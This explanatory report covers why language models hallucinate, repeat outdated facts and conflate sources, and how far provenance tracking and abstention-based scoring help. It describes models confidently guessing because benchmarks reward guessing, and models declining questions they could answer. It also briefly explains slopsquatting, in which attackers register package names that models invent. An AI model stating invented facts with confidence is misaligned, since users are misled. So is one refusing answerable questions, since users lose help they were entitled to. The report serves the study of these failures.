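# Why language models trained on a fixed corpus hallucinate, give outdated answers and confuse sources, and how far provenance tracking helps

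## How a language model stores text without its sources

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting which piece of text is likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. Developers train a model on a very large collection of documents, including web pages, encyclopedia articles, scientific papers and computer code. The model can then answer questions about much of what those documents contained without looking them up.

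A language model's typical errors include inventing a fact that no document contained, repeating a fact that is now outdated, and combining facts about different people or places into a single account. Training turns documents into numbers without recording which document supplied what, so neither the model nor its user can simply look up where an answer came from. Engineers have tried to fix this by tracking provenance, the record of where a piece of information came from, when, and through which steps.

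### Tokens, loss and weights

Before training, a program called a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which are common words, fragments of words and punctuation marks, and gives each one a number from a fixed list. The list for GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, has 50,257 entries. Researchers still use GPT-2's tokenizer, for example to train the experimental models in *Modular TTT* (2026), a paper on model design. Tokenizers split less common strings into several tokens. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "DEEPSEEK", which splits into D, EEP, SEE and K.

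The fixed collection of text from which a model first learns is its pretraining corpus. The learning procedure takes a stretch of tokens from the corpus and has the model compute a probability for every possible next token. It then compares those probabilities with the token that really came next in the document and computes a penalty, the loss:

loss = −log p(next token | tokens before it)

With natural logarithms, the loss is 0 if the model gave the real next token a probability of 1, 0.69 if it gave it one half, and 4.6 if it gave it one in a hundred. These probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are billions of adjustable numbers. Training changes each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the average loss. Practitioners usually call this stage pretraining, as the textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) explains. Post-training then turns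 the next-token predictor into something useful, such as an assistant that answers questions.

Most companies keep their corpora secret, but the Allen Institute for AI publishes everything that goes into its Olmo models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a corpus of 5.9 trillion tokens and two models, with 7 billion and 32 billion weights. The larger model was pretrained on about 5.5 trillion tokens, or roughly 170 per weight. At that ratio the weights cannot hold a complete copy of the corpus and instead hold whatever helped to predict it.

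### What the loss leaves out

An invented example shows what this means for facts. Suppose a corpus contains these pages and nothing else on the subject:

| Number of pages | What they contain |
|---|---|
| 400 | Pages from 2016 to 2022 naming Ada Brandt as mayor of Eastmere |
| 40 | Pages naming Tomas Reil, mayor of Eastmere since 2023 |
| 1 | A page giving Reil's birthday |
| 60 | Pages about a different town, also called Eastmere |

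Suppose also that each of the 440 mayor pages contains the words "The mayor of Eastmere is", followed by a name, and treat each name as one token. Which probabilities give the lowest loss? Izzo (2026), in *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions*, states the general answer. A model free to produce any probabilities at all does best by reproducing the corpus's own counts:

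p(next token | context) = count(context followed by that token) / count(context)

For Eastmere that makes 400/440, or 91 percent, for Brandt and 9 percent for Reil, with an average loss of about 0.30. A model that gave 90 percent to Reil, the current mayor, would have an average loss of about 2.1, so training would push its weights back towards the old answer. The formula has no term for a page's date, its publisher or whether its claims are true. *A Survey of Large Language Models Attribution* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2023) links hallucination to pretraining on texts that contain falsehoods, with the sole objective of predicting the next word.

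Real models only partly match the counts. Izzo compared the Pythia models, a family built for research with a public corpus, against exact counts from that corpus. In a sample balanced across short and long, rare and frequent strings, the predicted probabilities matched the counts almost perfectly for 20 percent of strings but differed widely for a long tail of others. Agreement generally grew with model size and training. When a user words a question in a way that never occurs in the corpus, there are no exact counts to match, and the model has to generalise. The 91 percent figure is therefore an idealisation, and a finished chatbot might answer quite differently, but it does show the direction in which training pushes a model.

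Developers also change the counts before training starts. Ettinger and colleagues discard web pages that score low on a quality measure and repeat the best ones up to seven times. If Reil's 40 pages were on highly rated sites and went in seven times each, while Brandt's went in once, Reil's share would rise from 9 to 41 percent even though nothing about Eastmere had changed.

A date or a publisher's name can still affect what a model learns when it appears in the text itself. If a page opens with "Eastmere Gazette, 4 May 2019", those tokens are part of the context, and a model that uses them can better predict whether "Brandt" or "Reil" follows. The loss does not require the model to learn the reverse, which would be to recover the newspaper or the day from the word "Brandt". The opening line also helps only if it is still there after the data is cleaned. For Olmo 3, the developers deleted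 references to web addresses from their collection of scientific PDFs and stripped the markup from Wikipedia.

Training can also mix text from unrelated documents. For efficiency, developers commonly join documents end to end and cut the result into equal lengths. In *Modular TTT* the lengths are 2,048 or 4,096 tokens, with no barrier between documents, so the end of one page can serve as context for the start of an unrelated one. In *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024) gave every document an identifier and tried to teach a model to cite it. The model linked identifiers to facts from neighbouring documents in the same sequence until they blocked the connection between documents. They describe ordinary models as "often oblivious" to the sources of what they have learned, and they blame standard pretraining, which does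 not provide for attribution.

By default, the finished weights contain no pointers back to the training data, according to *Tracing the Data Trail*, a survey by Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues (2026). An index of where particular knowledge appears in the training data would make up for this, but such records are rarely available for pretraining corpora, according to *LMEnt* (2025), a project that built a corpus with every mention of a person, place or thing marked.

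### Fixed weights and fresh documents

A language model is called static because its weights stop changing when training ends. Users' questions do not alter them. If Eastmere elects a new mayor next spring, the model will keep producing the same probabilities until somebody trains it again.

The parts of a training corpus also date from different times. In Olmo 3, the Wikipedia text dates from March 2023, a set of mathematical papers from April 2023, a set of mathematical web pages from September 2024 and the scientific PDFs from December 2024. A single reported cutoff, the date a developer gives for the end of the training data, doesn't show these differences, and a model's effective cutoff for a given resource can be much earlier.

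What a model can state from its weights alone is its parametric knowledge, and answering from that knowledge with no document to hand is closed-book answering. The alternative is retrieval-augmented generation, in which software fetches documents at the time of the question and places them in front of the model along with it. Pang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Sourcing*, put both into one expression. Slightly shortened, it reads

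P(y | x, E, T, θ)

where y is the output, x the user's input, T the training data, θ the weights that came out of training, and E any outside material. Closed-book answering is the case where E is empty. If E contains this morning's page from the Eastmere council, the word "Reil" is now part of the context, and the same frozen weights can give it a high probability. The retrieved page also has an address, and often a date, which the software can show to the user. The weights learn nothing from the episode. A later closed-book question meets the same model as before.

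### Three failures and their borders

If only one page in the corpus gives Tomas Reil's birthday, a closed-book model asked for it may well give another date, as confidently as it would give Einstein's. This is a hallucination, a plausible falsehood stated confidently, and in this case it has no basis in any source. Kalai and colleagues tried a real case. They asked DeepSeek-V3, an open Chinese model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong because his birthday is in autumn.

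A model asked who the mayor of Eastmere is may answer "Ada Brandt". Four hundred pages support this answer, and it was correct until 2023. It is now an outdated answer, meaning one that was once true but that later events have superseded.

A user might then ask for a short biography of the mayor. If the other Eastmere is a fishing port, the model might write that Tomas Reil, mayor since 2023, has promised to rebuild the town's harbour. But Reil's Eastmere has no harbour. This error is called source conflation, which means joining facts from different documents, entities or speakers as if they came from one, or crediting a fact to the wrong source.

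Researchers draw these distinctions differently. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) reports that only 35 percent of recent papers on hallucination define it as confident incorrectness. In *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) trace the word back to machine translation, where it meant output unrelated to the source sentence. It later came to cover unsupported statements in summaries, and then false statements about the world in general. They propose that anyone who uses the word should specify what counts as the truth and which source takes precedence when two conflict. For example, "Brandt" is false according to today's council records but well supported by the corpus.

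*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests for hallucination, uses the second standard. It compares a model's output with the training data and whatever the user supplied, and treats correctness about the world separately, as factuality. In one example, a model with data up to September 2023 gives Tokyo as the host of the latest Summer Olympics. The answer is wrong after the Paris Games of 2024, but it is not a hallucination. This report uses the terms the same way, mainly because the two problems have different remedies. A model that declines to answer when it has no basis will invent fewer birthdays, but it will probably still answer "Brandt" when 400 pages support that answer.

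A false claim that a model copies accurately from a bad page is harder to classify. Suppose the one page with Reil's birthday has a misprint, and the model reproduces it exactly. Bang and colleagues would not call this a hallucination, since they accept any support in the training data. Kalai and colleagues count any plausible falsehood as a hallucination, whatever its source, though they discuss copied errors separately, under "garbage in, garbage out". The model did what it was trained to do. The error came from the page, so the remedy is to choose better sources.

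A factually correct answer can still be a hallucination. Bang and colleagues imagine a user who supplies a document that places the 2024 Olympics on Mars and asks where, according to the document, they took place. A model that answers "Paris" is hallucinating because its answer contradicts the document. Similarly, a model that guesses a birthday will be right about once in 365 tries, but the correct guess has no more basis than the wrong ones.

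Most source conflation would count as hallucination under the HalluLens standard, since no document supports the combined statement. It deserves its own name because each part of the statement has a real source. Somebody who checks the biography piece by piece will find a page about Mayor Reil of Eastmere and a page about the harbour at Eastmere, and may conclude that the biography is correct.

Telling the failures apart requires knowing what the corpus contains, and usually nobody outside the developer knows this. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) points out that nobody has generally established that the answers to popular closed-book question sets, such as TriviaQA and SimpleQA, occur in a model's pretraining data. A wrong answer on such a test might be invented or might accurately repeat wrong or outdated text from the corpus.

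### Two meanings of "source"

Hohensinner and colleagues quote a definition of data provenance as "a record that describes the origins and processing of data". The idea is simple for a file in a database, but "origin" is ambiguous for a sentence that a model has just produced. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) separates the word's two meanings.

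Corroborative attribution identifies a source that supports a model's statement. The source can be any document, including one the model never trained on, and it would support the statement equally well if a different model had produced it. Contributive attribution identifies the data that caused the model to make the statement. Only training documents qualify, and the counterfactual test is to train a second model on the same corpus minus one document and see what changes.

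One can measure a document's contribution by how much the loss or the answer changes when the model is trained without it. Worledge and colleagues give the example of a model that answers "3,475 kilometers" to the question "What is the diameter of the moon?" The document contributed if the model trained without it answers "At least 3,000 kilometers", but not if it answers "3,475,000 meters", which means the same as the original answer. Retraining a large model for each document is far too expensive, so methods used in practice estimate the effect.

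The two kinds of attribution can identify entirely different documents. Suppose a closed-book model gets Reil's birthday right, and the council publishes an official biography of Reil after training has ended. The biography corroborates the answer but cannot have contributed to it. The document that contributed is the single old page in the corpus, which may no longer be online.

The problem is different for "Brandt". Removing one of the 400 pages leaves 399 out of 439 for Brandt, still 91 percent, so the answer does not change. Under the counterfactual test on answers, none of the 400 pages contributed, although together they produced the answer. Worledge and colleagues themselves doubt that a single document's influence is always noticeable in a large corpus, and suggest looking at groups of documents.

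Corroboration for "Brandt", on the other hand, is too easy to find. A page from 2019 contains the claim word for word. Worledge and colleagues assume that a question includes the time it was asked, so for a question asked in 2026 the page supports only the statement that Brandt was mayor in 2019. A checker that matches words and ignores dates will still accept the page as support for the claim. Worledge and colleagues allow that one supporting document can establish a claim as true if its collection is up to date, trustworthy and free of contradictions, but the Eastmere corpus fails at least two of these conditions.

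## Why models invent facts instead of abstaining

A model that lacks the relevant fact would do better to abstain, most simply by saying "I don't know", because no document supports an invented answer. Chatbots often guess instead. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) describe asking three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". A correct answer would have been the Production Guild of Great Britain.

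The *Nature* version of *Why Language Models Hallucinate* attributes invented facts to two causes. First, pretraining creates a statistical tendency to invent facts, even if the corpus contains no errors. Second, the tests that developers use to compare finished models reward guessing. Three of the paper's four authors work or have worked at OpenAI.

### From writing text to judging it

A program can avoid errors by answering every question with "I don't know" or by only reciting documents from an error-free corpus. Pretraining, however, trains a model to match the probabilities of text in general, and both programs do this badly. Kalai and colleagues therefore ask which errors to expect from a model that does it well.

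Their method connects writing with an easier task, judging whether a given text is valid. Let V be the set of valid texts and E the set of plausible texts that contain an error. The model's error rate, err, is the total probability it assigns to texts in E. In the judging task, which they call "is it valid", half of the examples come from the corpus, which they assume is free of errors, and the other half are picked at random from E. A classifier labels each example as valid or an error.

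Any language model can serve as this classifier because it assigns a probability to every text. The rule is to label a text valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, and to label it an error otherwise. If err_iiv is the share of examples that this rule gets wrong, then

err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The ratio |V|/|E| is small when there are many more wrong texts than right ones. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration by comparing the total probability the model gives to texts above the threshold with the share of real text that lies above it. A weather forecaster passes a similar test if the average forecast chance of rain matches the share of days on which it rains.

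The proof treats the classifier's two kinds of mistake separately. If the classifier accepts an error as valid, that error makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test examples, but the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, so the mistake adds at least twice as much to the model's error rate as to the classifier's. If the classifier rejects valid texts, those texts are below the threshold of 1/|E|. A calibrated model puts about as much total probability below the threshold as the corpus does. Valid texts can account for only a little of it, at most 1/|E| each and |V|/|E| in total, so the rest must be on errors.

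Birthdays show how tight the bound can be. Suppose a user asks for the birthday of someone the corpus never mentions, and the model always gives a date. Having no information about the person, it gives each date a probability of 1/365. This is below the threshold of 1/364, so the classifier rejects every date, including the right one. Right dates make up half of the test examples, so err_iiv is one half. No date is above the threshold, so δ is zero, and the bound is 1 − 1/364. The model's real error rate is 364/365, which is higher by less than a thousandth of a percentage point.

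Pretraining tends to keep δ small. If a model gave too much or too little probability to the texts above the threshold, multiplying all those probabilities by a constant would lower the loss, and training would normally make that improvement. Kalai and colleagues' preprint reproduces OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions. The pretrained model was well calibrated but became less so after reinforcement learning, a form of post-training that rewards good answers.

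### Facts that appear only once

A method devised by Alan Turing can estimate how often questions will concern facts that the corpus does not contain. The estimate is the share of observations that have occurred exactly once. If a naturalist has recorded 1,000 birds, and 50 of them are the only one of their species on the list, the next bird has about a 5 percent chance of belonging to a new species.

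Kalai and colleagues apply this to arbitrary facts, meaning facts that follow no pattern. They call a question a singleton if the corpus answers it exactly once. The singleton rate, sr, is the number of singletons divided by N, the number of training examples. With a probability of at least 99 percent,

err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where |E| is now the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has, or 364 for birthdays. If 20 percent of the birthday statements in a corpus are the only ones about their person, a pretrained model should get about 20 percent of birthday questions wrong. The size of the corpus matters for how firm this is. With a billion training examples and perfect calibration, the guaranteed minimum is 19 percent, but with a million it is just under 8 percent.

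In the theorem's proof, the errors fall on people whose birthdays the corpus never gives. The singletons serve only to estimate how common such people are, so the theorem does not imply that models get wrong whatever they have seen only once. The supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* describes an ideal model that memorises every fact it has seen, including singletons, and guesses evenly about the rest. Its error rate is at most the singleton rate plus 13/√N, so the theorem's lower bound is close to the best that a calibrated model can achieve. The ideal model would know Tomas Reil's birthday from its single page, but a real model might not, because its weights cannot hold everything.

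The same construction explains why adding "I don't know" to the corpus would not solve the problem. Suppose 30 percent of the replies to birthday questions in the corpus are abstentions. The ideal model then abstains on 30 percent of questions about unknown people and invents a date for the other 70 percent, because it has learned how often to abstain but not which questions to abstain on.

Models are less likely to get a fact wrong when the corpus repeats it. Country capitals appear many times, so their singleton rate is zero and the bound is uninformative. In practice, models rarely get them wrong. Spelling errors are also less likely, because spelling follows patterns that a model can learn.

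Models also make errors because they represent a problem badly. Kalai and colleagues illustrate this with trigram models, which were standard in the 1980s and predict each word from only the previous two. Such a model cannot distinguish "She lost it and was completely out of" from the same sentence beginning with "He", so it must get "her mind" or "his mind" wrong at least half the time. Counting letters is a modern example. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 when asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". DeepSeek-R1, a related model that writes out its reasoning first, spelled the word letter by letter and found one. Invented references probably have the same cause, since most publications appear in a corpus more than once.

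### Where the assumptions may fail

The assumption of an error-free corpus makes the result stronger, because real corpora contain mistakes that a model may also repeat. The theorem on arbitrary facts also assumes, less safely, that the right answers are random and independent of one another. Many real facts come with clues. A graduation year, for example, narrows down a year of birth, so a model can do better than guess blindly.

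The theorem also assumes that users' questions follow the same distribution as the training examples. Kalai and colleagues call this assumption unrealistic and expect even more errors when it doesn't hold. But errors could also be less frequent than the singleton rate suggests, for example if people ask mainly about celebrities. Kalai and colleagues cite experiments by Miao and Kearns that largely confirm the relationship between hallucination, singletons and calibration.

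The theorem's most important limit is that calibration comes from pretraining. Nothing in the theorem implies that a chatbot stays calibrated after further training.

### Whether every model must hallucinate

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) argues that no model of any size can avoid hallucination. Its first proof uses Georg Cantor's diagonalisation technique. It lists all possible models and all possible questions, and defines the correct answers so that the first model is wrong about the first question, the second about the second, and so on, which leaves every model wrong about at least one question.

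Mohsin and colleagues base another proof on the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given computer program will ever finish running. Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for all programs. If a model that always answers yes or no were wrong about only finitely many programs, adding a table of corrections would produce such an algorithm. The model must therefore be wrong about infinitely many programs. Mohsin and colleagues add that a model of finite size cannot store an unlimited number of arbitrary facts.

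Kalai and colleagues countered earlier claims that hallucination is inevitable by describing a simple machine that never hallucinates. It answers questions stored in a database, does calculations with a calculator, and outputs "I don't know" for everything else.

The disagreement is mostly about how to count an abstention. The halting proof lets the model output only yes or no, and the diagonal proof would count "I don't know" as an error because it differs from the defined truth. Mohsin and colleagues mention refusal but regard it as a sign of incompleteness. Their proofs establish that no model can answer every question correctly. Kalai and colleagues agree, writing in OpenAI's announcement of the preprint that accuracy will never reach 100 percent because some questions are unanswerable. But they add that hallucinations are avoidable "because language models can abstain when uncertain".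 A model that can abstain does not have to state a falsehood, though it may be much less useful.

The first theorem implies that when valid texts are hard to tell from errors, a model that makes no errors must be badly calibrated. To eliminate errors in that case, later training would have to move the model away from the probabilities that pretraining favours.

### Why later training leaves the guesses in place

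Post-training does reduce hallucination. Kalai and colleagues' explanation for what remains is that most tests score an abstention the same as a wrong answer.

Suppose a test gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −L for an error. If a model's best guess has a probability p of being right, the expected score for guessing is

p − (1 − p) × L

If a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses L points and an abstention scores 0, a guess with probability p of being right has an expected score of p − L(1 − p). This is above zero only if p is greater than L/(1 + L). Guessing therefore beats abstaining above 50 percent confidence with a penalty of 1, above 75 percent with a penalty of 3, and above 90 percent with a penalty of 9. Ordinary accuracy scoring has no penalty (L = 0), so any guess with some chance of being right beats abstaining. A randomly guessed birthday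 scores an average of 0.003 points under accuracy scoring and −0.99 points with a penalty of 1.

Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten influential benchmarks they examined give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, grades conversations on a scale from 1 to 10. Under its instructions, an abstention could score 3 or 4, below the 5 or 6 for a fair answer that contains factual errors. Web search does not remove the incentive to guess, because grading by accuracy still rewards a guess when the search finds nothing.

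The scoring rule can change which model ranks higher. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini got 20.6 percent right and 76.8 percent wrong. The newer GPT-5-mini got 16.0 percent right and 20.8 percent wrong, and did not answer the rest. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy, but if each right answer added a point and each wrong answer subtracted one, GPT-5-mini would score about −5 out of 100 and o4-mini about −56.

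But the evidence that benchmarks cause hallucination is indirect. Kalai and colleagues show that the usual scores reward guessing, and argue that developers choose their data, methods and models with those scores in mind. They did not train the same model under two scoring rules and compare the results.

### Stating the penalty in the question

Kalai and colleagues propose tests that state the scoring rule in each question, which they call open rubrics. A prompt might say that abstaining earns 75 percent of the credit for a correct answer, so the model should answer only if it is more than 75 percent sure. The same threshold applies if a correct answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer loses 3. Error penalties are an old idea, but a model cannot adjust to a penalty it does not know, and no single level of caution suits every penalty.

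A February 2026 experiment tested whether open rubrics would encourage developers to adopt a method that reduces hallucination. The method was a consistency check in which a model answers the same question twice and judges whether its answers agree. If they do, it gives the first answer, and otherwise it abstains. The experiment ran four leading models on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions, with and without the check. Each cell in the table gives the average score without the check and then with it.

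| Model | Rule not stated, L = 0 | Rule not stated, L = 1 | Rule stated, L = 0 | Rule stated, L = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

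The check lowers every model's accuracy, shown in the first column, but it also reduces errors. The share of wrong answers, which is the first column minus the second, fell from 28 to 9 percent for Gemini 3 Pro, from 44 to 14 percent for GPT-5, from 47 to 15 percent for Grok 4 and from 30 to 20 percent for Claude Opus 4.5. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject a method that removes between a third and two thirds of the errors.

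When the prompt stated the rule, the check improved every model's score at every penalty, including zero. Abstaining is pointless when the penalty is zero, so Kalai and colleagues had the model pick the better of its two answers there instead of checking whether they agreed, which makes that comparison slightly different from the others.

Stating the rule also changed the models' behaviour without any check. At a penalty of 1, Grok 4's score rose from 0.02 to 0.22. With no penalty and an instruction to guess, Claude Opus 4.5's score rose from 0.37 to 0.46, so it had been abstaining on some questions it could answer correctly. All four models were still overconfident. With stated penalties of 3 and 9 and no check, every model scored below zero, which is worse than abstaining on every question.

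Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely say how sure they want a model to be. A model that is cautious when a prompt describes a penalty for wrong answers might still guess when someone asks for Reil's birthday without mentioning one.

Some leaderboards have begun to count errors. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models, released a new version of its general index in which a factual test called AA-Omniscience makes up 15 percent of the score. Accuracy on the test contributes 10 percent and avoiding hallucination 5 percent, so knowing the answer still counts twice as much as admitting ignorance.

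### Training with a reward for abstaining

Developers can also reward abstention during training. Much reinforcement learning today uses an algorithm called GRPO, which has the model answer each question several times and then makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely. *TruthRL* (2025) gives the example of a group with one abstention and one invented answer. If only correctness is rewarded, both receive −1, so the model doesn't learn to prefer either. If a correct answer receives 1, an abstention 0 and an error −1, the abstention scores above average and the model learns to prefer it.

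Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, varied the reward for abstaining, which lay between the rewards for right and wrong answers. They trained two small models, Granite with 2 billion weights and Qwen with 4 billion, on medical exam questions with four options plus "I don't know". If the reward for abstaining is r, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining when the model's confidence is above (1 + r)/2.

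| Reward for abstaining | Confidence needed | Granite: correct / wrong / abstained | Qwen: correct / wrong / abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49.1 / 50.8 / 0 | 60.6 / 39.3 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46.4 / 46.4 / 7 | 60.0 / 33.3 / 6.5 |
| 0 | 50% | 15 / 6 / 78 | 55.7 / 27.0 / 16 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0 / 0 / 100 | 48.0 / 10.3 / 41 |

In the first row, neither model abstained. This is expected, because a blind guess among four options is right 25 percent of the time, so abstaining never scores better than guessing. At the highest reward, Granite stopped answering altogether, while Qwen made far fewer errors but also lost many of the correct answers it gave before training, when it got 67.5 percent right. The test set had only about 100 questions, so small differences in the table mean little.

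*KARL* (2026) offers an explanation for how a model can collapse into abstaining on everything. Early in training, many groups of sampled responses contain only wrong answers and abstentions. In those groups, abstaining always earns an above-average reward, so training reinforces it, even on questions the model could have learned to answer.

Jha and colleagues found the opposite problem on mathematics questions without answer options. Granite almost never answered "I don't know", so GRPO had almost no abstentions to reward, and after training the model still abstained on none of the questions. First training it on examples in which 30 percent of the answers were "I don't know" reduced errors from 54 to 26 percent, but it also reduced correct answers from 46 to 35 percent.

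Newer methods adjust the reward to the question. Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *TIAR*, estimate the model's confidence from its several attempts at a question and set the reward for abstaining accordingly. They report no loss of accuracy, but their method beat a fixed three-level reward on only 17 of 31 datasets, slightly more than half. How to teach a model when to abstain therefore remains an open problem.

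### The choice between answering and abstaining inside a model

A model may guess because it has no internal sign that it lacks the answer, or it may have such a sign and guess anyway. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports evidence for the second explanation in ten models with 3 to 14 billion weights.

Nguyen and colleagues looked at the scores each model gave to every token in its vocabulary just before it produced its first token. They took the highest score among tokens that begin an answer and subtracted the highest score among tokens that begin an abstention, such as the first token of "Don't know". If this margin is positive, the top answer token scores higher than the top abstention token. The sign of the margin matched whether the model then answered or abstained in 97.6 percent of cases.

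Some of the test questions were answerable. Others were not, either because they had no definite answer or because the answer was missing from the passage or documents supplied with them. In randomly chosen pairs of one answerable and one unanswerable question, the answerable question had the higher margin 81 percent of the time on average, compared with 50 percent by chance. The models therefore held some information about which questions they could answer. Yet the margin was positive for 27 percent of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11 percent for one Qwen model to 41 percent for one Gemma model.

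Nguyen and colleagues looked for the source of this in the model's components. Each layer of a model contains attention heads, which move information between tokens, and a block that processes that information. Each component adds its output to a running total, so the margin is approximately the sum of their contributions. The researchers attached an adjustable gate to every component and trained the gates to separate answerable from unanswerable questions. They then pushed all the gates toward open in one run and toward closed in another. Components whose gates resisted the push mattered for the decision.

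In the median model, these components made up 5.2 percent of the total. Those that favour answering were concentrated more in the earlier layers, and those that favour abstaining tended to come later. On unanswerable questions, the margin typically grew in favour of answering through the first 80 percent of the layers. It then fell sharply when the model went on to abstain, and otherwise kept rising for a while. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the correction exists but is often too late and too weak.

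They tested this by amplifying the components. Amplifying the abstaining components up to threefold reduced answers to unanswerable questions by about a third, but the models also wrongly declined 41.5 percent of answerable questions, up from 32 percent. Even amplifying them a thousandfold did not eliminate unsupported answers. Amplifying the answering components tenfold almost eliminated wrongful abstentions.

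The answering components evidently do more than push the models to answer; they also carry part of the information about which questions are answerable. Removing them made the models answer more often, not less, and made them much worse at telling answerable questions from unanswerable ones.

Nguyen and colleagues trained a small separate network to predict from the components' contributions whether the model should answer. It was right 81.4 percent of the time, 12.2 percentage points more than the margin alone, and reduced wrongful abstentions from 32 to 12.7 percent. On two question sets it had not trained on, the average gain was 6.9 points.

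The study covers only questions that nobody could answer from what the model had been given. Nguyen and colleagues did not examine wrong answers to questions that do have an answer, such as when Reil was born. They do cite earlier work closer to this case, on circuits that recognise names of people and things and cause the model to hallucinate when they misfire.

### How often current models invent facts

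Models still differ widely in the newest results from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which tests factual recall in fields such as law, health, business and software engineering. Its net score subtracts the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of correct ones, so each wrong answer carries a penalty of 1. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads with a net score of 67 and an accuracy of 79 percent, which implies that it answered about 12 percent of the questions wrongly.

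Artificial Analysis also publishes a hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get right. For Claude Fable 5.2, this was 12 out of 21, or about 57 percent, so when it lacked the correct answer, it gave a wrong one more often than not. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon had rates of only 4 percent, so they answered at most 4 percent of all questions wrongly.

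Which model is more reliable depends on how heavily errors are penalized. With a penalty of 9, the same answers would give Claude Fable 5.2 a score of about −29, while a model with a 4 percent hallucination rate would stay above zero if it got at least 27 percent of the questions right. A low hallucination rate does not by itself show that a model knows much. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest rate at 8 percent, and a model that always abstained would have a rate of zero.

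Progress has been fast. On the question set that Artificial Analysis used until October 2026, GPT-6 Astra led with a net score of 44. Claude Fable 5.1 followed with 43 and an accuracy of 67 percent, which implies that it answered 24 percent of all the questions wrongly. The new set leaves out questions that had become too easy, and most models score lower on it, so the change of questions is unlikely to explain the improvement from Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2.

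Software packages, which are ready-made pieces of code that programmers install by name, provide a clearer test because a public registry lists every package that exists. A model that writes code may name a package that does not exist. An attacker can then register that name and fill the package with malicious code, which is known as slopsquatting.

Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, repeated a large 2024 study of invented package names with five models released between October 2025 and March 2026. The models produced 199,840 responses to Python and JavaScript programming questions. Churilov checked every suspicious name against the live package registries with two methods, in two rounds at least 12 hours apart. Between 3.6 and 5.0 percent of the package names the models mentioned did not exist.

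In 2024, commercial models averaged 5.2 percent and open models 21.7 percent, and the best model had 3.6 percent. The open model in the new group, DeepSeek V3.2, had 4.8 percent, so open models may have caught up, but the best result had not improved in about two years. Churilov did not test the newest models, and ran GPT-5.4-mini at its lowest reasoning setting to save money.

Abstention also makes these figures harder to interpret. GPT-5.4-mini had the highest share of invented names among the packages it mentioned but the lowest share of responses containing an invented name, because it gave no usable code for 31.5 percent of the questions.

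All five models invented the same 104 package names. Blind guesses about arbitrary facts would rarely coincide like this. Package names follow conventions, so several models can produce the same plausible name even though nobody has used it. Within six months, people had registered about 1 percent of the invented names. At least 23 names that the models suggested had belonged to malicious packages, which the registries had since removed.

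## Why models repeat facts that have expired

Of the 440 pages in the corpus that name a mayor of Eastmere, 400 name Ada Brandt, the former mayor, so a model that followed frequency alone would give her name 91 percent of the time. Older facts often appear on more pages than the facts that replaced them. Brandt's pages accumulated over seven years and stayed online, while Tomas Reil had only recently become mayor when the developers collected the corpus.

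The count leaves out the wording of the question, dates in the text, how the developers selected pages, and post-training. A model may also have learned from text about other towns that later officials replace earlier ones.

How often a subject appears in the training data still matters in real models. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) tested 31 models on prompts that contradicted a fact from their training data. The more common the subject was in that data, the more the models tended to give the memorised answer instead of the one in the prompt. The effect varied between model families, and rewording the question could change the result substantially.

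The count also applies only when the corpus contains the newer fact. If Reil had taken office after the developers collected the corpus, no page would name him, and reweighting the pages could not produce the right answer. A model can therefore give an outdated answer either because the newer fact is missing from its weights or because the weights make it less probable than the old one. A model's reported cutoff is a poor guide to which cause applies.

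### Reported and effective cutoffs

Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*, tested whether a model's knowledge of a particular resource, such as Wikipedia, extends to the reported cutoff. They define the effective cutoff as the date of the version of the resource that best matches the model's knowledge.

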